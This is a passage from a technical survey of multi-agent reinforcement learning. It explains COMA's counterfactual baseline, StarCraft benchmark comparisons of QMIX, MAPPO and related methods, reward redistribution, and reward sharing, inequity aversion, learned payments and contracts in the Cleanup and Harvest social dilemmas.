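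$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s,(a_i', a_{-i})\big)$$

where $\pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ would choose $a_i'$ given its own history. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the expected team value if agent $i$'s action were redrawn while the others' actions stayed fixed. It has the same form as Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility.

Suppose the two workers each work half the time and the critic is exact. The table compares COMA's advantages with a shared advantage, which subtracts the team's average reward of 4.5 and gives both workers the result:

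| | COMA, first worker | COMA, second worker | Shared, both workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work (10) | 4 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Only the first works (6) | 3 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Only the second works (2) | −4 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Neither works (0) | −3 | −1 | −4.5 |

When only the first worker works, the shared advantage is positive, which makes the second worker more likely to rest. When only the second worker works, the shared advantage is negative, which makes that worker less likely to work. COMA's advantages have the right sign in every row.

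On average, however, the two methods push the second worker equally hard towards working. If we count discouraging rest as encouraging work, COMA's pushes are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and those from the shared reward are 5.5, −1.5, −2.5 and 4.5. Both average 1.5, but the shared reward's pushes have 50 times the variance, so a learner needs about 50 times as many trials to estimate the average as precisely.

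The averages agree because the baseline, written $b$ here, doesn't depend on agent $i$'s own action. A policy gradient multiplies the advantage by $\nabla \log \pi_i$, the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. The baseline's expected contribution is therefore

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\; b = b\,\nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

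This baseline is the free term from the first section, but without its difficulty over several steps. COMA subtracts the baseline inside the learning rule, from an estimate that already covers all future reward. The rewards themselves are unchanged, so an agent can't gain by steering its teammates towards a higher baseline.

With an exact critic, COMA reduces the noise in the gradient but leaves its average direction unchanged. In the three-action game from the previous section, agents that start at random would therefore still learn, on average, to avoid the one action that can lead to 8. Accordingly, Foerster and colleagues prove convergence only to a local optimum, under the usual assumptions for actor-critic methods.

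COMA's baseline needs only one forward pass of the critic. The critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has one output for each of agent $i$'s own actions, so a single pass gives the value of the chosen action and of every alternative. The baseline is the average of these values, weighted by the agent's current action probabilities. For five agents with ten actions each, the critic has ten outputs, while a network with one output per joint action would need 100,000.

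### How much the baseline added

Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with several simpler versions, training each one 35 times per scenario. In one version, each agent's critic saw only that agent's own observations. Another had a central critic but subtracted the value of the state, much like the shared column in the workers' table. The average win rates at the end of training, in per cent, were:

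| Scenario | Separate critics | Central critic, shared baseline | COMA | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 58 | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 19 | 39 | 47 | 63 |

The central critic raised the win rate by 13 to 27 points, and the counterfactual baseline added another 4 to 10. With three marines, the baseline's 4 points are within the reported uncertainty. So most of the improvement came from giving the critic more information, not from dividing the credit. (The separate critics also shared part of their network with the actors, so information wasn't the only difference.)

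COMA's average win rate was below the hand-written rule's on the map with dragoons and zealots. Its best trained agents did better, winning 65% there and 95% to 98% on the other maps. Central controllers with a full view of the map had won 99% to 100% of the five-marine battles and 61% to 90% of the battles with dragoons and zealots. Foerster and colleagues also tried critics with a separate part for each agent. They concluded that the main obstacle to larger teams was coordinating exploration rather than the central critic.

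### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a common set of 14 scenarios, known as SMAC, because results from different maps and versions of the game are hard to compare. SMAC uses StarCraft II, the sequel to the game in the COMA experiments, and has 2 to 27 agents on a team. Agents can see up to nine units away and shoot up to six. The default reward is the damage dealt, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for a win, all scaled so that a perfect battle earns about 20.

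The table shows final win rates in per cent for nine of the 14 scenarios and the average over all 14. The last column is for a rule that uses a view of the entire map and has the whole team attack the nearest enemy.

| Scenario | Independent learners | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots, equal sides | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots, equal sides | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
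| 20 zerglings and 4 banelings, equal sides | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 34 | 7 | 97 | 97 | 12 |
| 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | 7 | 0 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Corridor: 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of all 14 | 31 | 18 | 53 | 65 | 19 |

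COMA, the only method here that computes each agent's credit explicitly, did worse than independent Q-learners, which don't divide credit at all. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this to how the methods use data. COMA plays eight battles, updates its networks and discards the data, whereas the Q-learning methods keep the latest 5,000 battles and learn from a random sample of them after each new battle.

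In the 2020 journal version of QMIX, Rashid and colleagues tested another explanation, that COMA had a weaker network. They rebuilt its critic to resemble QMIX's, but this made little difference.

Rashid and colleagues also examined why QMIX beat VDN. In the two-step game, QMIX succeeded because its mixing network can be nonlinear, but that wasn't the reason in the StarCraft battles, where the trained mixing networks were almost linear for most of each battle. A mixing network with two layers and no nonlinearity performed nearly as well as the full method, while one with a single linear layer did worse on the harder maps. The two linear versions can represent the same functions, so the second layer apparently made the right function easier to learn. The central state also mattered, since VDN improved when they added a number based on the state to its sum, though it still didn't match QMIX.

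### PPO without a division of credit

If COMA's problem was that policy-gradient methods use data inefficiently, other methods of that kind should have failed too. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a standard policy-gradient method for single agents. It reuses each batch of data for several updates but limits how far they can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

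$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action gains nothing more once it has become 20% more likely than it was when the batch was collected.

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, ran PPO separately for each agent (IPPO). The agents shared network weights, but each critic saw only its own agent's observations, and every agent learned from the full team reward. IPPO won 80% of battles on the corridor map and 60% on the map with six hydralisks against eight zealots, beating QMIX on both. Without PPO's clipping, it performed poorly on all six maps tested. Lowering the learning rate instead didn't help as much, so clipping apparently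 does more than slow learning. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that it blocks the most damaging updates while teammates' behaviour is changing.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested IPPO and a version with a central critic, called MAPPO, on 23 StarCraft maps. MAPPO's critic estimates only how well the team should do from the current state, so it doesn't work out what any one agent contributed. Measured by the median of six runs, MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX on all 23 maps and IPPO did so on 21. Many of the margins were only a few points, but some of those on the hardest maps were large:

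| Scenario | QMIX, Samvelyan and colleagues | QMIX, Yu and colleagues | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 70 | 75.8 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 49 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 93.8 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 and 6 | 2 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 3 | 9.4 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| Corridor | 1 | 84.4 | 98.4 | 100 |

In the largest team, with 27 marines, MAPPO won more than twice as often as QMIX, even though MAPPO trains on an undivided reward. Such a reward should cause the most trouble in a team this size, since 26 teammates add noise to each agent's signal.

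Yu and colleagues found similar results outside StarCraft. In six simulated football exercises, MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3% to 16%. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, all the methods were about equal with two players. With five, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points out of 25, VDN 21.3 and IPPO 20.8. MAPPO's central critic helped in the five-player game, although all the players still received the same reward.

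### Why sharing the reward worked

Better tuning explains part of these results. Between the 2019 and 2021 studies, QMIX's win rate rose from 1% to 84% in the corridor and from 2% to 83% with three stalkers and five zealots against three stalkers and six zealots. The later study trained for up to 10 million steps and searched for good settings. These gains are larger than most of the differences between methods, so a comparison in which only one method is well tuned is weak evidence of which is better. Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX with as large a search as PPO, which makes their comparison more convincing.

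PPO needed careful settings. Yu and colleagues found that it did badly when it reused each batch too often, and that on 22 of the 23 maps it did best when each update used the whole batch at once. The critic's inputs also mattered. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that a central critic made PPO worse, but Yu and colleagues later found that it did about as well as separate critics or better. The results likely differ because SMAC's standard global state leaves out details about each agent, such as which enemies it can currently attack. Yu and colleagues got weaker results with that state on hard maps and better ones after adding each agent's own observations.

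PPO's advantage also depended on long training. The published results for RODE, a value-decomposition method, covered 14 maps and used fewer training steps. With the same number of steps, MAPPO matched or beat RODE on 10 of those maps, but on a map with a mixed force of ten units, MAPPO won 52% of battles while RODE won 90%.

These studies show that a team can learn well without dividing the credit, but dividing it may still help. The StarCraft comparison by Yu and colleagues didn't include COMA or any version of PPO with COMA's baseline. Moghaddasi's wildfire experiment is closer to a fair test because only the credit method changed. In that experiment, exact difference rewards beat the shared reward, but the learned counterfactual baseline didn't.

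The two-worker example suggests how PPO can learn without dividing the reward among agents. COMA's baseline reduces the gradient's noise without changing its average, and a larger batch also reduces noise. For the two workers, a batch 50 times as large would make up for the shared reward's higher variance. Yu and colleagues found that PPO performed poorly when its batches were too small. The comparison is inexact because clipping alters the gradient, but it may explain why an undivided reward does so little harm when simulated battles take little compute.

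SMAC's default reward probably helps too. When a shot does damage, the team's reward rises at the same step, so an agent doesn't have to work out which of its last hundred actions was responsible. The football exercises also gave frequent rewards. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that StarCraft battles may also let a team learn to coordinate in a series of easier steps, instead of requiring every agent to choose correctly at once. In a hunting game that punished failed attempts to cooperate, IPPO did get stuck on the safe choice, as one would expect from the small games, but the StarCraft maps they tested don't seem to have this problem.

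In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic objection to the benchmark. They trained agents given only their own identity and the time step. On four maps, including the one with 20 zerglings and four banelings on each side, these agents did as well with MAPPO as agents that could see allies and enemies. They also won often with 27 marines against 30. Units start in the same places every time and the battles vary little, so a team can memorise a sequence of moves. A network given only the time step could predict QMIX's team values with an average error below 12% on every scenario tested except five marines against six. Teammates this predictable also add less noise to the shared reward.

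However, memorised moves can't explain all of PPO's success. Ellis and colleagues found four maps, all in the table above, on which blind agents couldn't learn a good policy. IPPO beat QMIX by 12 to 75 points on three of them and tied with it on the fourth.

Ellis and colleagues then built SMACv2, a new version that draws the units and their starting positions at random for each battle. Blind agents failed on every map. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, by a wide margin on two maps. Most of the final results were similar, though, and MAPPO was often still improving when training stopped. MAPPO and IPPO performed almost identically. QPLEX, which can represent more team values than QMIX, did worse than QMIX on several maps. These comparisons used only three runs per method, but they suggest that PPO's lead over value decomposition depends on the benchmark.

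### When the reward comes only at the end

Frequent rewards for damage and kills make learning easier, but they can favour the wrong behaviour. Against six enemies with 50 hit points each, a win under SMAC's default reward, before scaling, earns 300 for damage, 60 for kills and 200 for victory, or 560 in total. A team that wins half its battles and does no damage in the others averages 280, while a team that always kills five enemies and then loses averages 300.

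SMAC also offers a sparse reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, with nothing in between. Researchers also call other variants "sparse". *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) rewards the team only once all the enemies are dead, and contrasts this with earlier "sparse" versions that also rewarded individual deaths. When the reward comes only at the end, the learning rule has to divide credit among agents and over time.

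One way to give earlier feedback is the potential-based shaping from the first section, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward at each step. Over a run of $T$ steps, the scores $\Phi$ of the states in between, called potentials, cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero whenever a run ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This depends only on the starting state, not on what the agents do, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. For example, suppose the potential in a battle is the fraction of enemies killed, and there is no discounting. A team that kills five of six enemies but loses the battle gains 5/6 during the fight, loses that 5/6 when the battle ends, and finishes with the −1 for losing. Each agent can have its own potential without changing the game's equilibria, though the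 agents may learn to play a different equilibrium.

Choosing a useful potential takes knowledge of the task. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, instead train a network to divide the final reward $R$ over steps and agents. Agent $i$'s share at step $t$ is

$$r_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\, w_t\, R, \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1, \qquad \sum_i w_{i,t} = 1$$

where $w_t$ is the weight of the step and $w_{i,t}$ is the agent's weight within it. If the two workers both work for two days and receive their 20 points only at the end, equal weights for the days and agent weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the first worker 7 points a day and the second 3.

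The network compares events across time and across agents, and it approximates Shapley values by sampling groups of agents. Its input includes the outcome of the run, so the credit it assigns to an early action can depend on the final result. It is also trained to predict each agent's actions, which is meant to keep its representation of events accurate. The agents then learn with MAPPO. Kapoor and colleagues report that TAR² learned faster and reached better final results than two earlier redistribution methods, AREL and STAS, in simulated football and in SMAClite, a lightweight imitation of the StarCraft challenge.

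They also claim that the redistribution is potential-based shaping and so preserves the best policies and the direction of the policy gradient. The formula above isn't enough to guarantee this. In their theory, each agent receives the original reward plus its own shares. An agent's incentives don't change if its total share is always the same fraction of $R$, but the fraction can depend on what the agent does. Suppose the second worker's share is 1 of the 10 points when both work, but 5.5 of the 6 points when only the first works. It then receives $10+1=11$ for working and $6+5.5=11.5$ for resting, so it rests and the team loses 4 points. Any series of payments can be written as changes in a running total, but potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policies only if that total ends at the same value whatever the agents do. Here it ends at the agent's share of the result,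 which can change with their actions.

Training doesn't rule out such a split either. The network learns to make its shares add up to the final reward. Because its input includes the outcome of the run, it could do this perfectly by giving every agent the same amount at every step. Many other divisions would fit equally well. As with VDN's terms, the team reward fixes only the sum of the shares, so the division the network learns depends on how it is built and trained.

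## Cleanup and Harvest: agents with conflicting rewards

In the StarCraft battles, the designer had one team reward and had to decide what each agent should learn from it. In a mixed-motive game, where agents' rewards partly agree and partly conflict, each agent already has its own reward, and the open question is whether it should learn from that reward or from something else. Researchers study this mostly in two small video games, Cleanup and Harvest, where agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for every apple they eat.

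### The river and the orchard

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo et al., 2018) uses both games with groups of five agents. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river that waters it. Once waste covers 40% of the river, apples stop growing. Each episode starts just past that point, so no agent can eat until some of the waste has been cleaned. An agent has to leave the field to clean, and it earns no reward for cleaning.

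Harvest has no river. An eaten apple may grow back, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of regrowth at each step | 0 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

In Harvest, picking apples quickly earns more reward at first, but a patch with no apples left never regrows. In both games, agents can fine each other. A fine takes 1 point from the agent that imposes it and 50 from its target.

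Both games are social dilemmas. Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect, but a single agent can often do better by defecting. To check this, Hughes and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams, which show what an agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate. They created defectors in Cleanup by taking away some agents' ability to clean, and cooperators in Harvest by stopping some agents from picking in sparse areas. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) runs the same kind of test on a variant of Cleanup, using agents based on the language model GPT-6-Luna. It tells some agents to care about the group and others to care only about their own score, and finds that the game is still a dilemma.

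Ordinary learning agents, each rewarded for its own apples, did badly in both games. Suppose that cleaning for a while lets ten extra apples grow, which the five agents share equally, but makes the cleaner miss four apples that the others eat. The group gains 10 points, but the cleaner gains 2 and loses 4. Its learning rule therefore discourages cleaning, which is correct for the reward it is given. Better credit assignment within that reward would only make the loss clearer, because most of the benefit of cleaning is in the other agents' rewards, which the cleaner's learning rule doesn't use.

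In Harvest, the agent that eats an apple gets all of its value, while everyone shares the loss of future apples. The temptation to overharvest therefore grows with the group. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained selfish agents on a version called Commons Harvest, adding one player at a time. With two to four players, the agents kept the orchard alive in all five training runs. With five to seven, they ate all the apples early and none grew back.

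### How much of the other's reward is enough

The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict in a form small enough to solve by hand. Each agent's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting pays 1 more whatever the other does, so two selfish agents end up with 1 each instead of 3. Now let each agent learn from a mixture, with weight $1-t$ on its own payoff and $t$ on the other's:

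$$r_i' = (1-t)\,r_i + t\,r_j$$

If the other cooperates, cooperating gives $3(1-t)+3t = 3$, and defecting gives $4(1-t)+0t = 4-4t$. If the other defects, cooperating gives $0(1-t)+4t = 4t$, and defecting gives $(1-t)+t=1$. Both comparisons are tied at $t = 1/4$, and cooperation is strictly better above it:

| Weight on the other's payoff | Other cooperates: cooperate / defect | Other defects: cooperate / defect |
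|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 / 3.2 | 0.8 / 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 / 2.4 | 1.6 / 1 |

Mixing the rewards works because of the free term from the first section. An agent's payoff here is 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. The 3 points are the free term, since they depend only on the other agent's action and so can't influence the agent that receives them. Mixing gives part of those points to the agent whose action produced them. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so it increases the agent's mixed reward once $3t$ exceeds $1-t$.

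The threshold depends on the payoffs. In the first section's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 5, an agent needs a weight of 2/5 to cooperate with a cooperator but only 1/5 to cooperate with a defector. Between those values, each agent does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, look for the smallest transfer that removes a dilemma. In their version the mixture is an actual payment. Before play starts, every agent commits to keep a share $s$ of whatever it earns and to divide the rest equally among the other $n-1$ agents:

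$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

For the dilemma above, the limit is $s = 3/4$. If $s = 1/n$, every agent receives an equal part of the total, which is the team reward up to a constant factor. (OpenAI Five, in the next section, also mixed each agent's own reward with its team's.)

Agents in larger groups usually have to share more of their reward. If the 3 points from an agent's cooperation are spread evenly over all the others, the same calculation shows that each of the $n$ agents can keep at most $3/(n+2)$ of its own reward. This limit is 3/5 for three agents, as Willis and colleagues found, and 1/3 for seven. If the agents instead stand in a ring and each one's cooperation helps only its neighbour, every agent can keep 3/4 in a group of any size by giving the remaining quarter to the one agent that helps it. Knowing who affects whom therefore makes the transfers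 smaller. Willis and colleagues compute the best pattern of transfers with a linear program, but it has $n\,2^{n-1}$ constraints, or about ten million for twenty agents.

### Seven agents sharing their apples

Nobody can list every joint policy in Cleanup or Harvest, so in the 2025 study Willis and colleagues estimated the limit by training. Seven agents with separate networks first learned from their own rewards, using PPO, the algorithm from the previous section. This deliberately gave them a selfish starting point. The agents then learned to play with less and less of their own reward, for 9,000 episodes at each level. The estimate is the largest share at which the group's total was not statistically worse than the best total at any level. These are the average totals over five runs near the limit:

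| Share each agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | | 4,313 |

Willis and colleagues place the limit between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. An agent with a share of 0.29 values its own apple 2.5 times as much as an apple eaten by any other agent, and an agent with a share of 0.25 values it twice as much. The change in Commons Harvest is sharp, but the Clean Up estimate is less certain because the result at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06 and the study used a cutoff of 0.1. The more common cutoff of 0.05 would have put the limit at 0.29 or above.

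In one recorded Clean Up run, three selfish players cleaned at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with shared rewards, one of these players cleaned full time, ate no apples, and received only its share of the others' rewards.

An alternative is to give every agent the full team reward. Willis and colleagues compared this with the estimated limit in separate runs that started from policies trained alone, and the estimated limit did better in both games. They suggest that an agent that keeps more of its own reward has an easier credit assignment problem and is less likely to become lazy. This fits the noise calculation in the first section, though they didn't measure the noise directly.

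Even with shared rewards, the seven agents in Commons Harvest collected less than a single trained agent could collect alone, so they would all have earned more if six of them had stayed out of the way. In a third game, with mushrooms instead of apples, sharing didn't raise the total at all. Willis and colleagues traced this to the game not being a dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run from eating the kind that rewards everyone. PPO usually failed to learn this because the benefit came many steps later. Poor results from selfish learners can therefore come from a failure of temporal credit assignment rather than from conflicting interests.

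### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues changed the rewards in a different way. They borrowed a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, in which people dislike earning less than others and also, usually to a smaller degree, dislike earning more. With $N$ agents, agent $i$ learns from

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

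The $\alpha$ term is a simple model of envy and the $\beta$ term a simple model of guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets $4-4\beta$, so it does better by cooperating if $\beta$ is above 1/4. But an agent that cooperates with a defector gets $-4\alpha$, while two defectors have equal payoffs and so no penalty. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Inequity aversion can sustain cooperation in this game, but unlike a large enough transfer, it doesn't make cooperation the better choice against a defector.

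In Cleanup and Harvest, agents eat at different moments, so comparing their rewards step by step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues compare running totals that fade over time:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

This also explains how a small $\beta$ can matter. Their best results came from $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) later used the same $\beta$ with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. At these settings, an agent that is ahead of everyone and eats one more apple loses about $0.05/(1-0.9405) = 0.84$ points in later penalties, before discounting, so the apple is worth little to it.

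Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group's total was high. Envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly and envy helped much more. A single envious agent among five was enough to keep the orchard alive, because it fined the agents that over-picked. Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what an agent has to learn. Cleaning is the quickest way to reduce guilt, since it produces apples for others, but a fine can't teach an agent to clean. Harvest only requires agents to stop over-picking, which a fine can punish as it happens.

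When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy penalty, the benefit disappeared. The penalty seems to work partly because it comes early, when an agent pulls ahead, rather than later, when the apples run out.

The method assumes that unequal rewards are a sign of selfish behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the agents start out unequal, because one prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the disadvantaged prisoner serves six years and the other serves one. If only the disadvantaged prisoner defects, they serve five and three. Defecting narrows the gap from five years to two, so envy gives the disadvantaged prisoner an extra reason to defect. Demir and colleagues instead compare where each agent stands within its own range of rewards, which puts both prisoners at the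 same level when they cooperate. They report that cooperation then emerges faster in unequal versions of these games.

### Paying the cleaner

A payment can reward a specific action, so the agents that eat apples could pay the one that cleans. Yang and colleagues gave each agent a second neural network that decides what to pay the others. Agent $j$ then learns from

$$r_j^{\text{total}} = r_j + \sum_{i\neq j} p_{i\to j}(o_i, a_{-i})$$

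where $p_{i\to j}$ is the payment from agent $i$, which depends on what $i$ observes and what the others did. The payer trains this network to increase its own reward from the game after the recipients have learned from the payments, minus a cost for paying.

In each round of training, the agents play an episode and give each other incentive rewards. The recipients update their policies, and all the agents play a second episode. Each giver then calculates how different incentives would have changed the recipients' updates, and how those changes would have affected its own reward in the second episode. An ordinary learner that treated giving incentives as just another action would have trouble learning its value, because the benefit usually comes many episodes later.

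Yang and colleagues prove that two agents that can reward each other converge to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting gains an agent 1 point whatever the other does, so an agent prefers to cooperate once the other gives it over 1 point more for cooperating than for defecting. Its cooperation is worth 2 points to the other agent. The proof doesn't deduct these rewards from the agent that gives them, but giving slightly more than 1 point to gain 2 would still be worthwhile.

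In a second game, one agent can earn 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if another agent gives up 1 point to pull a lever. Two agents that could reward each other came close to the best possible total of 9. In a three-agent version, which needs two agents at the lever, agents of this kind came close to the best total of 8. Agents that couldn't give rewards never learned to earn a positive total. Agents that could give rewards only as an ordinary action sometimes succeeded, but their results varied widely over 20 runs.

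Yang and colleagues then trained two agents on small Cleanup maps. One learned to clean, while the other ate nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected more than inequity-averse agents did, and almost as much as a central controller. At several points in training, the apple eater gave larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing, although it later rewarded misses too.

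These payments, however, cost the payer almost nothing. The learning rule multiplied their cost by 0.0001, so a payment of 2 points counted as a loss of 0.0002. Yang and colleagues found training sensitive to this number, because a high cost drove the payments to zero before the agents had learned what they were for. The Cleanup result therefore shows that an agent can learn whom to reward and for what, but not that it would do so if each payment reduced its own reward by the full amount.

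### Agents with different owners

All three designs assume that somebody can change what every agent learns from. If different people or companies own the agents, an owner may refuse and can benefit from refusing. An agent that learns only from its own apples does well among guilty agents that clean for it, and Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are easy to exploit. *CoopEval* (2026) makes the same objection to methods that train language models to be cooperative, since these methods depend on well-meaning users or providers choosing to deploy them. Agents can also misuse payments. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the payer got its partner to cooperate and then defected against it.

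The usual response is to leave the agents selfish and let them sign binding agreements. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if everyone accepts. The contract lists payments between the agents for particular states and actions, and the payments sum to zero. The agents can still act as they like. In Cleanup, an agent might offer a fixed amount for each polluted square that another agent cleans.

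Christoffersen and colleagues use the same prisoner's dilemma as Yang and colleagues. Suppose the contract makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5. If only one defects, both end up with −1.5. Each agent now does better by cooperating, getting −1 rather than −1.5 if the other cooperates, and −1.5 rather than −2 if the other defects. Both therefore cooperate, and nobody has to pay. Two selfish agents would sign, because they expect −1 each with the contract and −2 without it. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can see the full state and have a rich enough set of possible contracts, every equilibrium in which all threats are credible maximises the group's total reward.

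*Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which transfers that add up to zero leave every agent at least as well off as before. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), players commit to payments that the others receive only if they keep to an agreed plan. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), every language model tested in *CoopEval* defected when there was no such mechanism, and the most effective remedies were contracts and mediation, in which agents can let a third party choose for them.

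Contracts resolve the objection only where something, such as a court or a program that makes the payments automatically, can enforce them. An owner may also have a good reason not to sign. In the game of Chicken, a player gets 4 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 if both cooperate. Willis and colleagues point out that a player who expects the other to cooperate without a contract would lose a point by agreeing to a transfer that makes both cooperate.

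Another problem is that the proposer keeps all the gains from the contract in the proof by Christoffersen and colleagues. In their prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could demand 1 point from the other agent for signing, which would leave that agent at −2, the same as without a contract, and the proposer at 0. The total is the same as when both get −1, so the two results are equally good by the theorem's standard.

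### Which result is best

Hughes and colleagues report several measures of how a group has done, because no single number describes it. Total return is the sum of all agents' rewards. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. For equality, they use

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

where $R_i$ is agent $i$'s total over the episode. Equality is 1 if everyone earns the same.

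These measures can disagree completely. Suppose two agents share an orchard for 1,000 steps, with three possible results:

| | Agents' apples | Total | Equality | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent tends the orchard, the other eats | 0 and 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 500 |
| Both pick fast until nothing is left | 45 and 45 | 90 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Both hold back, then pick slowly | 40 and 30 | 70 | 0.93 | 600 |

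Each result comes first on one measure, and comparing the results in pairs doesn't produce an overall winner either. The first beats the second on total and sustainability, the second beats the third on total and equality, and the third beats the first on equality and sustainability. A learning algorithm can pursue any of these goals, or a weighted mix, but someone has to choose the goal or the weights.

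The measures also depend on choices about what to count. Two agents that strip the orchard in the last few steps of an episode raise both their total and the average step at which they collect apples, though they leave nothing behind. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of fast versions of these games, instead counts the apples still on the map. The envious agents in Harvest preserved the apples, but their group lost much of its return to fines, so how well it did depends on whether fines count.

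The same is true of shared rewards. A group might have one full-time cleaner and six agents that eat 100 apples each, with every agent keeping a quarter of its own reward and splitting the rest equally among the others. If the transfers change the agents' actual scores, the cleaner gets 75 points and each of the others gets 87.5. If the transfers exist only in the learning rule, the agents behave the same way, but the cleaner gets nothing. A designer who cares about equality has to decide whether to measure rewards before or after the transfers.

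A designer may find it easier to rank examples of behaviour than to write a reward for each agent. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) infers rewards from such rankings. The rankings are based on a measure of how well the group withstands disruption, so the designer chooses a collective goal before any learning begins. A later section covers related methods for inferring rewards from behaviour.

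## Dota 2 and Capture the Flag: teams trained against each other

The agents in Cleanup and Harvest can all do better by cooperating, but when two teams compete, one can win only if the other loses. A win may be due as much to an agent's teammates or to weak opponents as to the agent itself.

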